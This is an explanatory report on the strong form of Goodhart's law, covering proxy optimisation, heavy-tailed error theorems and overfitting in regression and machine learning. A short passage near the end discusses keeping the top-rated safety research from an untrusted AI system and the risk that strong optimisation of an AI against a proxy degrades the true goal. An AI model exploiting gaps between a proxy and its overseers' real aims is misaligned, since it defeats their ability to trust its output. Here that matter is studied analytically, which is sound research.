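# The strong form of Goodhart's law, and how better optimisation of a proxy can make outcomes worse

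## What the strong form of Goodhart's law claims

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed the effect in monetary policy in the 1970s, and people now apply it to examinations, citation counts and the training of machine-learning systems. The law is ordinarily taken to mean that optimising a measure eventually stops improving outcomes. The strong form, which the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein named in 2022, is the claim that optimising a measure effectively enough makes outcomes worse than if nobody had optimised it at all.

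Standardised testing in schools illustrates the terms involved. Parents and ministries want well-educated children, which is the goal, G. Nobody can measure this directly, so schools use test scores as the proxy, M. The two differ by a discrepancy, ξ, so that M = G + ξ. The discrepancy covers everything besides learning that affects a pupil's score, such as luck, coaching and familiarity with the question format. Optimisation pressure is how hard the school tries to raise M.

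Under mild pressure, a school finds that its pupils cannot do fractions and teaches them how, which raises both M and G. Under heavier pressure, it drills old papers, which raises M but leaves G about the same. Under still heavier pressure, the drilling takes time from history, music and long essays, which the test does not cover, so scores keep rising while the education gets worse. *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) opens with this case. Establishing how far this has happened in real schools would take empirical evidence beyond the example.

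### From monetary targets to the strong form

*Goodhart's law* (2018) is Goodhart's own account of how the law originated. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have explained some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

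At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it as an offhand joke based on limited observation and did not expect anyone to use it seriously. He says the best place to find the line now is the 1984 reprint of *Problems of Monetary Management*.

Keith Hoskin generalised Goodhart's remark in 1996 to every measure that becomes a target. The wording most people know comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's sentence is about a correlation and Strathern's is about the quality of a measure, and neither implies that outcomes get worse. If a central bank's monetary target stops tracking inflation, the bank can no longer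 use it to control inflation, but inflation need not be any higher than it would have been without the target.

Campbell's law, which arguably came first, is closer to the strong form. According to this law, heavy use of a social indicator in decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

Sohl-Dickstein published his version on 6 November 2022: "When a measure becomes a target, if it is effectively optimized ..." He based it on overfitting, in which a machine-learning system fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. At first the proxy and the goal improve together because they are similar. Once optimisation has exhausted that similarity, the proxy keeps improving but the goal does not. The goal then gets worse, and ends up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all." He found no existing name that fitted, and also considered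 calling it "the strong law of unintended consequences".

### Four outcomes on one curve

The formal statement and the gloss on it are different claims, because an outcome can become worse than it was at its best and still be better than it was at the start. People discussing Goodhart's law often confuse these claims with each other and with two milder outcomes. A toy curve helps to distinguish them.

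Suppose a school spends t hours a week on test drill. Let the average score be M = 50 + 6t and let actual learning, on the same scale, be G = 50 + 6t − t². In this made-up example, the first hours of drill teach something real, but each further hour displaces more valuable lessons than the one before. The score exceeds learning by t².

| Hours of drill (t) | Score (M) | Learning (G) | Discrepancy (ξ) | Outcome |
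|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | No optimisation |
| 2 | 62 | 58 | 4 | Growing gap |
| 3 | 68 | 59 | 9 | Stall |
| 5 | 80 | 55 | 25 | Reversal |
| 6 | 86 | 50 | 36 | Back to the start |
| 8 | 98 | 34 | 64 | Net harm |

The gap between score and learning opens with the first minute of drill. At two hours the test overstates what the pupils know by four points, but they know more than they did before, and nobody has a reason to stop. At three hours the goal stalls, so a little more drill still raises the score but adds nothing to learning. On this curve the stall lasts only an instant, while on others the goal stays flat. Reversal begins past three hours, when more drill reduces learning. A school at five hours would do better by cutting back, though its pupils still know more than those at a school with no drill. Past six hours, learning drops below where it began. Only this last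 stage, net harm, meets Sohl-Dickstein's full claim.

A reversal is a reason to optimise the proxy less hard, while net harm is a reason to ask whether the proxy should be a target at all, particularly if nobody can control how hard people will optimise it. Showing a reversal requires measuring the goal separately from the proxy and finding that it fell from a peak. Showing net harm requires knowing how things stood, or would have stood, with no optimisation, and that comparison is usually harder to get outside a laboratory.

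This seems to weaken some of Sohl-Dickstein's examples. He presents the obesity epidemic as the result of trying to make a population healthier by improving its access to nutrient-rich food. That may well be a reversal, but a population with too much to eat can still be healthier than a hungry one, in which case there is no net harm. He calls his list "possibly facile", and it reads better as suggestions than as demonstrations.

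Later writers use "strong" for a different condition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law strong when proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores. This is closer to reversal. If schools are spread evenly between zero and five hours of drill on the curve above, a higher score goes with less learning among the top scorers, so the condition holds even though every one of those schools is above 50. They use a separate term, "infinite", for cases where the expected goal falls without limit.

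Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "strong" only for cases where the expected goal falls towards its lowest possible value as the proxy threshold rises. This condition is stricter than Sohl-Dickstein's. If learning fell from 50 to 34 and stayed there, when the lowest possible value was zero, he would still count that as harm, but it wouldn't meet their definition. So whether a proof or experiment that reports a "strong" Goodhart effect bears on his claim depends on which condition it tests.

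### Why the optimiser's curse explains only the gap

The most familiar explanation of Goodhart effects is the optimiser's curse, which is that the option that looks best on a noisy estimate usually turns out to be worse than it looked. Suppose a ministry tries ten reading programmes, each worth five points of learning, and the trial results have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two points. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the winning programme appears to be worth about eight points but delivers five. If the ministry tries a hundred programmes, the largest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the winner appears to be worth about ten points but still delivers five.

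Searching harder has widened the gap between the results promised and the results delivered, but it has not harmed the pupils. If the programmes do differ in quality, the search helps, because the winner will on average be better than a programme chosen at random.

Sohl-Dickstein makes this point in a long footnote to his post. He thinks the nearest existing concept to his own is "Goodhart's curse", a term from the website Arbital, but its definition includes the optimiser's curse as the mechanism, and he argues that this is the wrong mechanism. The optimiser's curse explains why a proxy diverges from the goal, but not why the goal would get worse in absolute terms. The argument is sound as long as the errors are independent of the quality of the options. If the worst programmes also had the most variable errors, picking the top score would tend to pick bad programmes, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang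 base their infinite case on a dependence of that sort.

So the strong form requires another condition. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that in machine learning, the condition is that a model's capacity is too closely matched to the complexity of its task, though he acknowledges that understanding of this is "both incomplete and actively changing".

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The standard list of candidate mechanisms predates his post. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on an earlier post by Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which breaks the link between proxy and goal in a different way.

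Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse, in which choosing on an imperfect proxy means choosing partly on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest of the four variants to overcome, using Bayesian statistics. They can both be right, because a coach who knows how loosely height predicts skill can lower his expectations to match, but that will not make height a better guide to skill. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, selecting on the proxy still achieves more of the goal than not selecting, so this variant alone creates a gap between proxy and goal without making the outcome worse. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* denies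 that it is a Goodhart effect at all.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its limit, so that a rule linking measured wind to damage fails in the severe storms where it matters most. A simplified model can fail in the same way. On the drill curve, a researcher who had only seen schools with up to an hour of drill would find learning and scores rising nearly in step, since the t² term is at most one point in that range, and would have no warning of what happens at eight hours. *Embedded Agency* likens the extremal variant to extrapolation and the regressional one to interpolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

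In causal Goodhart, intervening changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If a planner builds enough windmills in one place because a model predicts strong wind there, the windmills will slow the wind. This can happen without any noise or misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can then achieve less than a moderate one.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In the usual example, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras, kill them and collect the money, and there ended up being more cobras than before the bounty. Of the four examples, this is the only one in which the outcome is plainly worse than at the start. The historical evidence for it is also the weakest, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed".

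The taxonomy classifies failures by mechanism, not by severity. Extremal, causal and adversarial failures can each lead to anything from outcomes that stop improving to net harm, depending on the numbers, and they often occur together.

### Whether too much efficiency is efficiency at all

Sohl-Dickstein's title attributes the harm to efficiency, which is open to a reasonable objection. Efficiency, properly speaking, is how much of what you really want you get for what you spend, so a school system that produces perfect scores and worse-educated children is very inefficient. On this view, the mistake was to trust one questionnaire completely when it was, say, 60% accurate. An efficient reformer would have allowed for that uncertainty from the start by using several measures and trying several teaching methods. She would not measure everything, because data also costs money, and a system could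 in the extreme case spend its whole budget on assessment and have nothing left for teaching.

The reply is that institutions can't use that definition in practice, because nobody can calculate it. The real goal can't be observed directly, which is why a proxy was needed in the first place, so people judge efficiency by what they can count. *Don't over-optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a comic example in which a planner called Bob tries to cut the time it takes Alice to reach her hotel. Measured by travel time, each of his plans is more efficient than the last. A driver who speeds to the helipad gets the trip down to 57 minutes, and paying landowners to let the helicopter land closer should bring it under 55. Bob is soon considering a private jet that takes off from the street and a skydiving instructor to land Alice on the hotel roof.

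Much of this dispute is over a word. If efficiency means success at one's real aims, the strong form of Goodhart's law is a contradiction in terms. It becomes a claim one can test only if efficiency means how effectively an optimiser raises the proxy. (The Jevons paradox is about efficiency in a third sense: engines that need less coal for the same work make coal power cheaper, and total coal consumption can go up as a result.)

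The objector and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about remedies, even setting aside what "efficiency" means. The objector proposes reasoning better about uncertainty, which works to the extent that the optimiser has some idea of how its proxy might be wrong. Sohl-Dickstein also puts better proxies first on his list, but he adds friction, random noise and stopping early. These deliberately reduce efficiency in the measured sense, and they might still help when nobody knows where the proxy fails.

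## Selecting on a noisy proxy, and why the tails of the error matter

The optimiser's curse widens the gap between expected and actual results, but the reading programmes in the earlier example never got worse as the ministry searched harder, because the errors were normally distributed. With some other error distributions, stricter selection brings actual results back down. This depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

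Most of the mathematics treats optimisation as selection from a large pool. Every option has a true value G and a score M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between the two. The optimiser keeps only the options whose score reaches a threshold m. Optimising harder means raising m, or equivalently keeping a smaller share of the pool, and the result is judged by the average G of the options that remain. The simplest version assumes that ξ is an error independent of G, so knowing an option's true value doesn't help predict how wrong its score will be.

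### Normal errors

Suppose G and ξ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an option scores 4. Goal and error are interchangeable here, so on average each contributed half of the score, and the expected goal is 2. An option that scores 6 has an expected goal of 3. In general, the expected goal is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). With a noisier proxy, the expected goal still rises with the score, but more slowly.

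The split is even because the normal distribution thins out so quickly in its tails. Two moderately unusual values are much more likely than one extreme value. For example, the combination G = 2, ξ = 2 is about 55 times as likely as G = 4, ξ = 0. A high score therefore nearly always includes a fair amount of real quality.

The proxy becomes less informative as selection tightens. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across the whole pool, 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.22 within the top 0.01%, so a ministry comparing finalists learns little from which of them scored highest. But tighter selection still picks better finalists, with an average goal value of 1.9 in the top 1% and 2.8 in the top 0.01%.

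El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. They find that it holds up as long as the share of options kept is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. If the proxy's overall correlation with the goal is 0.9, this threshold is the top 12% of options. If it is 0.99, the threshold is about two options in a hundred billion.

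### A stall, and a return to the average

Now suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ξ follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. However large an exponential error already is, the chance that it is larger by a further fixed amount stays the same. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it by another 0.1 therefore divides every option's chance of passing by e (about 2.7), whether the option is good or bad, so the mix of survivors doesn't change. The average G of the survivors rises from 0.5 with no selection to 0.9 when the ministry keeps the top 10% of the pool, and it stays at 0.9 however much further the ministry narrows it.

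In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. Suppose the goal is the same as before, but the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. The proxy's correlation with the goal is then 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.94 with exponential error, but strict selection on the proxy gives much worse results.

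| Score threshold (m) | Share of options kept | Average goal among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.84 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 10 | About 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

For thresholds m above 1.1, the average value of the goal is exactly m / (2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as m rises. Raising the threshold therefore increases the average up to a peak, then reverses the whole gain from selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this happens across a family of power-law errors when the goal has a bounded range.

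Their explanation depends on how far, on average, a large error exceeds a given threshold. This average excess is the same at every threshold for an exponential error, but grows with the threshold for a power-law error. If the power-law density falls as x^(−β), an error known to exceed x exceeds it by x / (β − 2) on average. In the example β is 4, so the average excess is half the threshold.

If the threshold is 2, perfect options (G = 1) need an error of at least 1 to pass. Those that pass overshoot the threshold by 0.5 on average, so their average score is 2.5. Worthless options (G = 0) need an error of at least 2, and those that pass overshoot by 1 on average, so their average score is 3. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it can fall to about −0.5.

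Quality matters less as the threshold rises. The perfect option is eight times as likely as the worthless one to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.4 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. At the higher threshold, both options need a very large error to pass, so the one-point difference in their quality hardly matters.

### How tightly to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb that the share of the pool selected should be no smaller than ε, which equals √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. By their figures, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting no fewer than the top 49%, and 0.99 the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the rule were right, nearly every competitive examination in the world would be selecting too small a share of its candidates.

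The figures seem to contain a slip. The calculation sets the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 to 1, when it is actually 1/12. Correcting this divides each share by √12, or about 3.5. A correlation of 0.9 then supports selecting the top 14%, and 0.99 the top 4%, while the top 1% needs a correlation of about 0.9994. (The same slip affects their formula for where the goal stalls under exponential error. For small errors the level should be about 1 − ε/√12, not 1 − ε√12.)

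The power-law example supports the correction. At its correlation of 0.96, the rule as printed gives a stopping point of the top 30%, where the average goal is 0.84. The corrected rule gives about the top 9%, very near the true peak. Under the corrected rule, the share at which to stop is roughly the standard deviation of the error divided by the goal's range.

Even the corrected rule applies only to goals with a bounded range. If some options are extraordinarily good, selection can go much further before it backfires. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case in which both goal and error follow power laws, the error has a much heavier tail, and ε is 1/256. The reversal appears only when selection narrows to around the top one in four million options.

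### Which tail is heavier

Thomas and Kwa (2023) treat the question more generally in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post. A high proxy score can come from a high value of the goal or from a large error, and selecting for high scores mostly picks whichever is more common.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a high proxy score most likely comes from a moderate contribution from each. When both have heavy tails, it most likely comes almost entirely from one of them. Suppose that both have a density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴ and that they add up to a score of 20. A split of 20 and 0 is then about 1,100 times as likely as a split of 10 and 10. Nearly every top scorer is therefore either excellent with an accurate score or mediocre with a very inaccurate one, and the relative weight of the two tails determines which kind is more common.

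The post gives two results. Suppose the error has a heavy tail (strictly, a slightly stronger property called subexponential), and the chance of an error above x, divided by the chance of a goal above x, grows faster than x. Then the average goal returns to its unselected level as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the average goal rises without limit, or to its maximum if it has one. Thomas and Kwa call an outcome "catastrophic" when the optimiser does no better than if it had not selected at all, which this report calls a complete reversal without net harm.

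The linear factor matters because harder optimisation can still improve the goal when the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that when goal and error both follow power laws, the correlation among top scorers turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, but their proof only covers density exponents that differ by more than 1, which is also Thomas and Kwa's condition. If the exponents differ by less, the average goal value keeps rising with the threshold. For example, if they differ by 0.5, only about one in √m of the options above a high threshold m is there because its goal value is high, but each of those has a goal value of about m, so the average is about √m.

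For a bounded goal and a log-normal error (one whose logarithm is normal), El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate numerically that the average goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the calculations involve very small numbers and may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, Thomas and Kwa's result implies that it can't last, because log-normal tails are heavy and the average must eventually return to where it began.

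### Why an independent error cannot do net harm

In the power-law example, the average value of the goal fell towards 0.5 but never below it. No independent error can push it below 0.5, whatever the error's distribution, and the proof is short.

Write s(g) for the chance that an option of value g reaches the threshold. This is the chance that ξ is at least m − g. A better option needs a smaller error, and every option draws its error from the same distribution, so s(g) never falls as g rises. The average goal among the survivors is

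E[G | M ≥ m] = E[G·s(G)] / E[s(G)].

Now draw two options at random, with values G and G′. The product (G − G′)(s(G) − s(G′)) is never negative, because the better option has at least as good a chance of passing. Its average can't be negative either, and multiplying out shows that this average equals 2(E[G·s(G)] − E[G]·E[s(G)]). So E[G·s(G)] is at least E[G]·E[s(G)], and dividing both by E[s(G)] gives

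E[G | M ≥ m] ≥ E[G].

Thomas and Kwa set this result as an exercise for their readers. It requires very little beyond independence, and holds even if the error is biased, heavy-tailed, or far larger than any difference between the options. The same reasoning applies to an optimiser that draws n options and keeps the one with the highest score.

Noise that is unrelated to quality can cause a gap, a stall or a complete reversal, but it can't make the chosen option worse, on average, than one picked at random. In this model, selection can do net harm only if the error depends on how good the option is. The proof ignores the cost of selecting, such as the money a ministry loses if it spends its budget on trials and ends up with an average programme.

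### When bad options have the wildest errors

Suppose that 90% of a ministry's reading programmes are worth 1 point each, and their trials measure this exactly. The other 10% are worth 0 points, but their trials give either +3 or −3, with equal chances. Scores are right on average for both kinds of programme, so an audit for bias would find none.

A programme picked at random is worth 0.9 on average. With a threshold of 1, the ministry drops the half of the bad programmes that scored −3, and the average rises to 0.95. With a threshold of 2, it drops every good programme and keeps only the bad ones that scored +3 by chance, so the average falls to zero. Strict selection therefore does worse than picking at random, even though the scores are unbiased and none is off by more than three points.

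El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average value of the goal can fall without limit as the selection threshold rises. In their construction the goal is never positive, and an option's shortfall below zero follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so terrible options exist but are rare. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, and only its tail differs. The chance of an error above x falls as 1/x⁴ for the best options and nearly as slowly as 1/x³ for the very worst. At high enough thresholds, the terrible options' greater chance of a huge error outweighs their rarity, which drives the average down.

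The average goal falls very slowly. An option with shortfall h has a rarity of e^(−h), and its heavier tail contributes a factor of about exp(−ln m / (1 + h)). The product of the two peaks at h = √(ln m) − 1, so the typical survivor's shortfall grows only as √(ln m). If the error has the same variance as the goal and the threshold is a million, fewer than one option in a billion billion gets through, and even then the average goal has dropped only from −1 to somewhere between −3 and −4. The theorem is best read as a warning that checking the mean and variance of an error can't rule out unlimited harm, and it is much weaker evidence that anyone would meet such harm in practice.

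Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the damage comes much sooner. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. An option of value g gets an error above x with probability exp(−g[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Very large errors therefore occur almost only in options that are nearly worthless. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal approaches (η/m)^(b−1), which shrinks to zero, the lowest value the goal can take.

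For η = 1 and m = 10, this formula gives an expected goal of 0.01 when b = 3 and 0.001 when b = 4. So the lighter tail seems to do ten times as much damage, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. This happens because, with a lighter tail, an option has to be worse for the same error to be likely. An error of 10 is only likely for options worth about 1/100 or less when b = 3, and about 1/1,000 or less when b = 4.

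The formula holds only in the limit, and a threshold of m = 10 is too low for it to be accurate. Calculating the average directly gives 0.14 for b = 3 and 1.13 for b = 4. The average for b = 4 is better than with no selection, because about one option in 8,000 is worth more than 9 and passes on merit. By m = 30, options that pass on merit are negligibly rare, and the formula is accurate, giving 0.0011 for b = 3 and 0.000037 for b = 4.

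Majka and El-Mhamdi compare the two tails at the same threshold, but a given threshold is harder to reach when the tail is lighter. If the same share of options is kept instead, the lighter tail is no worse in the limit and much safer before it. The share that passes is itself about (η/m)^(b−1), so at high thresholds the expected goal roughly equals the share kept, whatever the value of b. If an optimiser keeps the top 0.1%, then with b = 3 the threshold is about 32 and the average goal is about 0.001. With b = 4 the threshold is just over 10 and the average goal is still about 1.

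Dependence between goal and error does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider the case in which the two are jointly normal and correlated. The expected goal changes in proportion to the threshold, with a slope of Cov(G, M) / Var(M). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Even without that assumption, harder selection always helps for jointly normal variables if the proxy is positively correlated with the goal across the whole pool. If the goal and the error are negatively correlated, the goal can even rise faster than the proxy. A proxy can help at first and do net harm later only if its relationship with the goal differs between the extremes and the ordinary range, which can't happen with jointly normal variables.

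### Weak, benign and strong

The two papers' different meanings of "strong" belong to larger sets of labels, which also divide up the milder outcomes differently.

| Label | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | No such label | The correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still goes to its highest possible value |
| Weak | The correlation among top scorers is near zero | The expected goal stays below some level short of its highest possible value |
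| Strong | The correlation among top scorers is negative | The expected goal goes to its lowest possible value |
| Infinite | The expected goal falls without limit | No separate label; this counts as strong |

With independent normal errors, the Goodhart effect is weak by the older definitions, because the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but benign by the newer ones, because the goal keeps rising. With an independent power-law error and a bounded goal, the effect is strong by the older definitions but weak by the newer ones, because the goal's average settles at 0.5, above its minimum of 0. The exponential stall counts as weak under both papers' definitions.

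The earlier school examples showed that neither version of "strong" is the same as net harm, and the reading programmes show this more clearly. With a threshold of 2, the average value falls from 0.9 to zero, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang's test can't be applied because it needs a correlation, and every programme that passes the threshold has the same score and the same value. The case is strong by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition because zero is the lowest value in the pool. Adding one harmful programme that always scores badly would make the case weak by that definition without changing the result of the selection.

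### What is known about tails in practice

There is little direct evidence about how heavy the tails of real errors are. Thomas and Kwa raise the question for a plan to have an untrusted AI system produce AI safety research and keep whatever human judges rate most highly. In their model, whether this beats picking at random depends on how heavy the tails of the judges' errors are compared with those of the research's true quality. They say they don't know whether true quality has a heavy tail, and conclude that the safe course is to make sure the errors have a light one.

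They also doubt that either of their main assumptions holds. Training a system is not the same as selecting from a pool, and errors are probably not independent of quality. Ambitious plans can have larger effects and are harder to judge, so very good and very bad plans would both tend to have large errors. But some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give indirect reasons to expect heavy tails. Power laws are common in language, networks and economics, and feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings may generate them, as seems to happen in their small simulation of a recommender system. They also point out that a test score may have no extreme values while real outcomes do. The largest overestimates then occur for the worst outcomes, so if the goal has a long tail of disasters, the error has a long tail too. They call this argument speculative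 because it drops the assumption of independence. It is also incomplete, since a disastrous option does harm only if it scores well enough to be chosen, and the argument does not show how often that happens.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more confident. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, a regime in which the goal moves against the proxy and can fall without bound "plausibly represents the default", because the discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for anything better. They infer this from the theorems, not from measured errors, and I think the theorems support it less well than the paper suggests.

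An independent error never takes the average value of the goal below its starting point, however heavy the error's tail. The average can fall without limit only if the worst options have the heaviest error tails. Maier and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

Measuring the tails of the error directly would require both the proxy score and the true value of each option sampled, and the true values usually can't be measured. Even a thousand such pairs would provide little information about errors rarer than one in a thousand, which are the errors that matter when an optimiser keeps one option in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list measuring the tails as an open problem. They add that the available sample is often biased, and that someone would also have to test whether the errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi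 call for empirical studies of which kinds of task have heavy-tailed losses.

Someone optimising a proxy can try to make the error's tail lighter without knowing how heavy it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging several independent scores, the obvious method, leaves a tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed score. With the power-law error from the earlier example, averaging three scores makes a very large error about a ninth as likely, but the tail keeps its shape, so strict enough selection still brings the goal back down. Robust statistics offers better tools, the simplest being the median. The median of three scores is badly inflated only if at least two of them are, so if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a huge error, the median has a chance of about three in a million. That calculation assumes the scores' errors are independent, which they often won't be if the judges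 share the same training or blind spots.

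## Overfitting in machine learning, and why larger models can escape it

Overfitting is probably the best-measured case of Goodhart's law, because machine-learning researchers can check the goal directly. Suppose an engineer wants a model that recognises dogs in photographs it has never seen. She can't train it on those, so she collects a sample of labelled photographs and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its average error on the sample, called the training loss. A low training loss is the proxy and a low error on new photographs is the goal. If she keeps some labelled photographs out of the training set, she can use them to estimate the error on new photographs at any point and compare it with the training loss.

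Early in training, the model improves on both the training photographs and new ones. It first learns features that recur in many photographs, such as the shape of a dog's muzzle, because these reduce the training loss most, and they also apply to new photographs. The details left to learn are increasingly specific to the training sample, such as a wrong label, or three dogs that happened to be lying on red sofas. Fitting these details still reduces the training loss, but a model that treats red sofas as evidence of dogs will make new mistakes on other photographs.

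### Ten points and three models

Sohl-Dickstein's post includes a toy experiment on how overfitting depends on model size. He fitted three models to the same ten data points, each pairing a number x with a number y. All three were random-feature models, which add together fixed, randomly chosen functions of x using adjustable weights. They had 4, 10 and 10,000 weights.

The 4-parameter model could not pass through every point, but it produced a smooth curve near them. The 10-parameter model passed through all ten points but swung wildly between them, so its predictions for new values of x would be very poor. The 10,000-parameter model also passed through all ten, so it had the same perfect score on the proxy. Unlike the 10-parameter model, it was useful, because its curve ran smoothly between the points.

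With ten weights and ten points, generally only one solution fits the points exactly, even if it requires extreme weights. With 10,000 weights, infinitely many solutions fit, and the fitting procedure can find one with small weights. The 10-parameter model has the close match between capacity and task that Sohl-Dickstein blames for the strong form. By his rule of thumb, the match is close when the number of parameters is within "a few orders of magnitude" of the number of training examples, but that range is so wide that it arguably includes his own 10,000-parameter model. For linear regression, the dangerous range is known much more precisely.

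### A regression that does worse than predicting zero

Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus random noise with variance σ². The features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and an analyst has n = 100 samples. She estimates the weights by least squares, which minimises the squared error on those samples. Because of the noise, even predictions made with the true weights would have an average squared error of σ² on new data. The excess error is how much higher her average squared error on new data is than σ².

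Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give exact formulas for the average error. When the model includes every relevant feature and p is at most n − 2, the excess error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1).

This comes to about 1.0σ² with 50 features, 10σ² with 90 and 98σ² with 98. With 98 features and only 100 observations, some combination of features will hardly vary across the observations. The data barely constrain the weight on that combination, so least squares chooses the weight that best fits the noise, and this weight is often very large. In new data the combination varies by its usual amount, and the large weight turns that variation into large errors.

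The baseline for net harm here is a model with all its weights at zero, which always predicts zero. Its excess error is the signal strength r², the sum of the squared true weights. If r² is 5σ², the 90-feature fit has twice that excess error, so optimising the proxy has made her predictions worse than if she had ignored the data.

Once p is at least n + 2, infinitely many sets of weights fit the samples perfectly. If the analyst takes the set with the smallest sum of squares, the excess error becomes

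r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n / (p − n − 1).

The first term is lost signal. A hundred samples provide information about only 100 directions in a p-dimensional space of weights, and the fit has no component in the others. The second term is the error from fitting noise, which shrinks as p grows because the fit can spread the same adjustment over more features. This gives the following results for n = 100 and r² = 5σ², with errors in units of σ².

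| Features (p) | Average training error | Excess error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| No fit, predict zero | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 98 |
| 102 | 0 | 100 |
| 110 | 0 | 12 |
| 150 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 5.0 |

Between 98 and 102 features the average error is infinite. The fall in error beyond this peak is called double descent because in many models the error also falls before climbing to the peak.

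In this example, net harm occurs only between 83 and 126 features. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the general limits for large samples, which depend only on the ratio of signal to noise. It also shows that if the signal is no stronger than the noise, every fit with more features than samples is worse than predicting zero. Extra capacity then brings the error down towards that of predicting zero, but never below it.

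The earlier proof that noise unrelated to quality can't do net harm doesn't apply here, because it requires good and bad options to have the same distribution of errors in their scores. For any fixed set of weights, the training error equals the true error on average, but with 100 samples its standard deviation is about 14% of the true error. The worst sets of weights therefore have the most variable scores, like the worst reading programmes in the earlier example, and least squares searches through all of them at once.

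### When the largest model is the best one

The table makes the small models look better than they should, because each row is a different problem. The signal has the same strength in every row but is spread over exactly the p features that the model uses. An engineer choosing a model's size faces one fixed problem, and a small model may leave out features that matter.

Belkin and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on 100 features, the signal is 25 times as strong as the noise, and there are 40 samples. The modeller doesn't know which features matter most, so she picks some at random. On a scale where the signal strength is 1, the total error is 1.04 if she predicts zero, 1.72 if she uses 20 features, infinite around 40, and 0.67 if she uses all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, and every model with fewer features than samples does worse than predicting zero.

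It is the best only because she is choosing features without knowing which matter most. If she knew their order of importance, and the squared weight of the jth feature were proportional to 1/j², the same formulas would give an error of about 0.12 for a model with the top 14. Extra capacity can make up for not knowing the order, but in this case knowing it would help far more.

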